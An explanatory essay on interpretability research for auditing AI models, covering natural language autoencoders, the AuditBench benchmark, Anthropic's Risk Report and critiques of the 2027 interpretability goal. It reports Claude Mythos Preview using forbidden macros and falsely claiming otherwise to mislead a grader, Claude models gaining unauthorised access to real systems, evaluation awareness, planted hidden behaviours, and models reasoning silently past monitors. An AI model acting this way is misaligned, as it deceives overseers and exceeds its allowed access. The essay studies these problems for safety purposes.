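Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

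Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Claude began to use it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that its training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples.

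The NLA helped the researchers explain why Claude was answering in the wrong language, a fault anyone could see without it. They could confirm the explanation by reading the data.

In another case, automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. One test gave Claude a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only as Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

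An NLA gave more worrying evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model used a macro (a shortcut for repeating code) although its instructions forbade macros, and added a line to its script claiming it had used none. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false claim, but the NLA also gave evidence about the motive. The model hadn't mentioned a grader in its written reasoning, while the NLA's descriptions referred to one that the model was trying to mislead.

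### Invented details and unobservable beliefs

NLA descriptions also include false claims about the text. When Claude was writing a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims occur at a substantial rate, and that further training doesn't reduce it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

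Researchers can't check a claim about what the model believes by reading the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. This matters most for evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

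The researchers had no direct record of Claude's beliefs to check these figures against, so they changed conditions that should affect those beliefs. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the NLA's measure of awareness, and adding the evaluation-awareness direction to the activations raised it. These results are good evidence that the NLA responds to something real, but they don't show that Claude suspected a test on exactly 26% of the coding problems.

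In the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness of being tested than Claude had openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long, but the NLA also missed this awareness at tokens right next to Claude's statements about testing.

### More planted problems

Anthropic also tried NLAs on the reward-model objective from 2025. This time an AI agent was the auditor and had to find the objective without any training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs are an advance on the tools of 2025, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs.

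The result is harder to interpret because the describing model began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned about the reward-model errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this would also be true in a real audit, but the NLA may have drawn on its own knowledge as well as the activation. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual odd behaviours but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor wouldn't know the right layer in advance. When auditors could search the documents used in the first stage of training, search alone did well and the NLA gave no benefit.

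A test with one planted objective can't show how a tool performs across different kinds of problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models with 14 hidden behaviours spread across them, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. All the main results come from versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

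| Tools available to the investigator | Kind of tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings for answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat and one interpretability tool (average of five) | Internal | about 35% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write many varied prompts. They then make the faulty model continue a piece of text, write the user's next message or continue an answer already begun. A model trained to keep a secret in its own answers may reveal it in these less familiar tasks. The average for the interpretability tools is calculated from Sheshadri and colleagues' results for different groups of models. It is almost the same as for chat alone because the tools helped the investigator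 with some models and made it do worse on others.

Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All were also trained not to confess to it, in a milder or a stricter form. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training, and reduced success by nearly four percentage points on models with the stricter training. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stricter training, the black-box tools hardly helped either, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

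SAEs did help in some cases. In one group, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But with each of two of the automated black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 runs. In another model, the SAE showed features related to programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests. The investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the problem.

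These results count against the 2027 goal, since only black-box tools found the planted behaviour more than half the time. They aren't conclusive, because Sheshadri and colleagues published the benchmark before NLAs appeared, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the clues. However, researchers trained narrow faults into all 56 models, and these may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

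### The Risk Report and the incidents that audits missed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The section on misalignment makes eight main claims, none of which mentions interpretability. Evidence from inside the models is most relevant to the third claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, so its clearest role is in the last of these arguments. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, so the NLA measurements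 hadn't settled how common it is.

Outside reviewers had little chance to test Anthropic's internal evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

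Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they weren't. A false belief that it is being tested can therefore make a model more dangerous and its tests less informative.

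Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, a black-box method. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose language switching the NLA had helped explain. That incident wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

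NLAs couldn't have done a search of that size. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA would generate 5 million tokens to cover a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Auditors must therefore choose a few passages for the NLA to describe, and they usually use black-box methods to find them.

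## Why researchers doubted the goal, and how two laboratories changed course

Two critical responses to Amodei's essay appeared within a month, in May 2025. Neel Nanda doubted that interpretability, or any other current method, could provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent AI. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that researchers could usefully reverse-engineer large networks at all. Neither response discusses the exact wording of the 2027 goal, and the two arguments affect it to different degrees.

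### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and he still thinks it would be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal processing than its answers. But he complains that people who reason this way judge the flaws of black-box methods more harshly than those of interpretability. He later corrected his account of Amodei's position but stood by his arguments.

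The most basic problem is that SAEs and transcoders rebuild activations imperfectly, so they miss things. Researchers can also misread the features they do find. They have no ground truth, meaning an independent record of what a network is computing, to compare with their explanations. They rely instead on indirect measures, such as how closely an SAE rebuilds an activation, and a good score may not mean they have understood the model.

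Nanda also thinks that models have a messy "long tail" of many rough rules, special cases and half-learned habits, alongside some clean, readable structure. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but he isn't sure. Most of the field's best results came from toy models or models that were already out of date. Nanda thinks researchers could probably overcome this limitation with a lot of help from AI, which would add another source of error.

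Finally, a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda's other objections hold even if no model ever does this. He wasn't very confident in these predictions about future research and felt unable to say what thousands of AI researchers might achieve.

### What a clean scan would show

Researchers can more easily use interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. They can investigate any signs of a deceptive plan that a tool finds, but if it finds none, there may be no plan or the tool may have missed it. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be confident that it isn't deceptive.

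Much depends on the scan's catch rate, the share of faulty models it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and the scan wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound ones. Then 855 sound models pass, along with any faulty ones the scan misses.

| Catch rate (invented) | Faulty models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
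| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 1 | 855 | 0.1% |

In general, if a share $p$ of models is faulty, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that a model is faulty after a clean scan is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

A clean result from the 80% scan cuts the risk from 10% to 2.3%, which would still be worrying if the problem could cause a catastrophe. A clean result from the 40% scan leaves most of the original risk.

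Nobody knows how often scans catch problems that arise naturally, so a developer with a clean scan can't tell which row of the table applies. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that some misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Nanda still wanted people to invest in interpretability, as one of several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. Even a weak tool can be valuable if it catches problems the others miss. Suppose black-box tests catch 80 of the 100 faulty models in the example. The 40% scan will find about 8 of the remaining 20 if it misses problems independently of those tests, but none if it misses the same models they do.

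Nanda saw a use for probes that run constantly, since they take little compute, and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they find something. He also thought interpretability could suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then verify in other ways. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps.

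Nanda used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The 2027 goal covers only "most" problems, and presumably only in the models available then, so Nanda could be right and Anthropic could still meet it. His argument is stronger against the hope that a brain scan could clear a model of deception.

### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability researchers are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. AI models also have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections between them, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with large-scale patterns.

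Researchers who doubted the goal also argued that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short explanation must therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

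Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. They cite a 2020 paper on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model. One method's maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a second dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and identified components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's latest example is DeepMind's disappointing SAE results, and they call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

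Their alternative is representation engineering, a method of looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison too.

### Replies to the objection

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the general claim that complex models can't be understood. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand, because the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a similar comparison, adding that researchers can observe every number in a model and repeat experiments as often as they like. It also argues that the field is young, with probably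 fewer than 150 full-time researchers.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells an interpretability product, Silico, and Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised together, but he conceded a good deal in it.

Full access to a model gives researchers an advantage over biologists, but it doesn't make the explanations shorter. Potts's description also fits a single pass through a network better than it fits an AI agent, which usually picks its words partly at random and acts on websites and other programs outside the model.

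The argument about size is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one fault. When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, researchers needed to find the bad training examples, which they could do without explaining the rest of the model. But a claim that a model will never deceive anyone covers every unusual case, so a short explanation can't easily support it. This is close to Nanda's point about proving absence.

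Potts largely agreed with the critics about the field's record on safety. He cited numerous cases where interpretability had helped engineers improve models, but in August 2025 he still couldn't name a success story in AI safety. His example was an update that had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. As far as the public knew, people found the fault by observing the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

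Later work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 produced successes of roughly the kind Potts wanted, so "roughly nonexistent" is now too harsh a description. However, the Sonnet experiment used a single direction across many neurons, which is much closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to reverse-engineering. So are the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect an internal signal of cheating.

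Some newer evidence favours the other side. Cammarata revisited the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Hendrycks and Hiscott had treated neurons with several unrelated meanings as a sign that bottom-up explanation might be hopeless, but this result suggests that at least some of that mixing was avoidable. It does not show whether anyone can combine millions of readable neurons into a useful explanation.

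Their objection has limited bearing on the 2027 goal, which doesn't require bottom-up tools. Anthropic could accept nearly everything in the article and still try to reach the goal with probes, steering and natural-language descriptions of activations.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that over the past year their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning.

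Part of the reason was disappointment with the progress of more ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe several obstacles to a full explanation. SAEs still have significant errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network to find out what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Modern models also often work through long chains of reasoning and repeated use of tools, so explaining one pass through the network explains only a small part of what they do. The team also lists superposition, which Cammarata has since disputed, but the other obstacles would remain even if he is right.

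Models had also become more interesting to study. By late 2025 they showed hints of scheming, recognised when they were being tested, and cheated on tasks, so researchers could investigate these behaviours directly instead of guessing how future systems would behave.

The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, one proxy task is to try to suppress that behavior in a current model that shows it. But a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically.

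The team wished it had worked this way sooner. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda says he learned little from the first half of 2024, which the team spent making SAEs score better on mediocre measures. The team learned much more by testing SAEs on practical tasks, as in the comparison with linear probes. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, SAEs didn't beat a direction taken from one pair of prompts.

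The new strategy is also less ambitious. Researchers had hoped to understand a model so fully that they could say for sure it contained no deception. As an example of a more tractable problem, Nanda describes a model that has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Researchers would try to establish whether it was scheming or confused, and present evidence good enough for others to act on.

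In a comment on the announcement, Hendrycks praised Nanda for changing course publicly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter worried that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would be used.

An OpenAI interpretability researcher defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay argues that this would help distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour that look the same from outside, for example to tell whether it is scheming, and would be more likely to apply to future models. To show progress, it compares a 2022 circuit that used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, with newer circuits that explain behaviours of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons.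 The comparison isn't quite fair, as the essay partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained the newer models from scratch to be easier to interpret. The essay suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, from 2018, as the next target, so even this optimistic account offers little prospect of fully explaining a leading model by 2027.

DeepMind's team also still considers completely reverse-engineering models one of several approaches worth trying, but it thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on a different one.

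### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that doesn't show in the text a model produces and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic science, including work on how models generalise from their training.

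Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, attributes the difficulty to interference between features and to behaviours that several mechanisms produce together. DeepMind's team had described similar obstacles a year earlier.

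Demand for practical help had also grown. After Claude's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic needed to explain publicly what had gone wrong, and the explanation often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Sina says the team investigates such cases by changing the context, resampling the model's responses and examining its activations. AI research agents have made early progress in finding the parts of a model involved in some alignment problems, a small test of the possibility that Nanda felt unable to judge in 2025.

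Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, the same general approach as natural language autoencoders. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now they are an additional check that may catch what black-box monitors miss, roughly the role Nanda had proposed.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

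In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer. He knew that this reasoning can be unfaithful, but he expected that a model working at the limit of its abilities would need to write down its intermediate steps, which a monitor could then read.

This safeguard is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nanda's argument may still hold for the hardest tasks, but as models get better at solving problems silently, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks, including harmful ones.

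The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. The decline of written reasoning as a safeguard makes Amodei's case for interpretability more urgent, but developers who turned to interpretability instead would be relying on a method that Anthropic doesn't yet trust as its main defence.

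### What has become of the 2027 goal

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the 2027 goal or set a new date for it, but its later statements are more modest. It writes that its interpretability team's techniques make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning", without saying how much of either they detect. The slower pace and new laws that Amodei called for in autumn 2026 could reduce the danger even if interpretability arrived late.

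Anthropic may still be pursuing the goal despite its change of priorities. Detecting misalignment is closer to the goal's wording than explaining a whole network is, so the team may now be working on the goal more directly than in April 2025. But research that produces useful results 6 to 18 months after December 2026 would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, and half of that period falls after the deadline, even on its latest interpretation.
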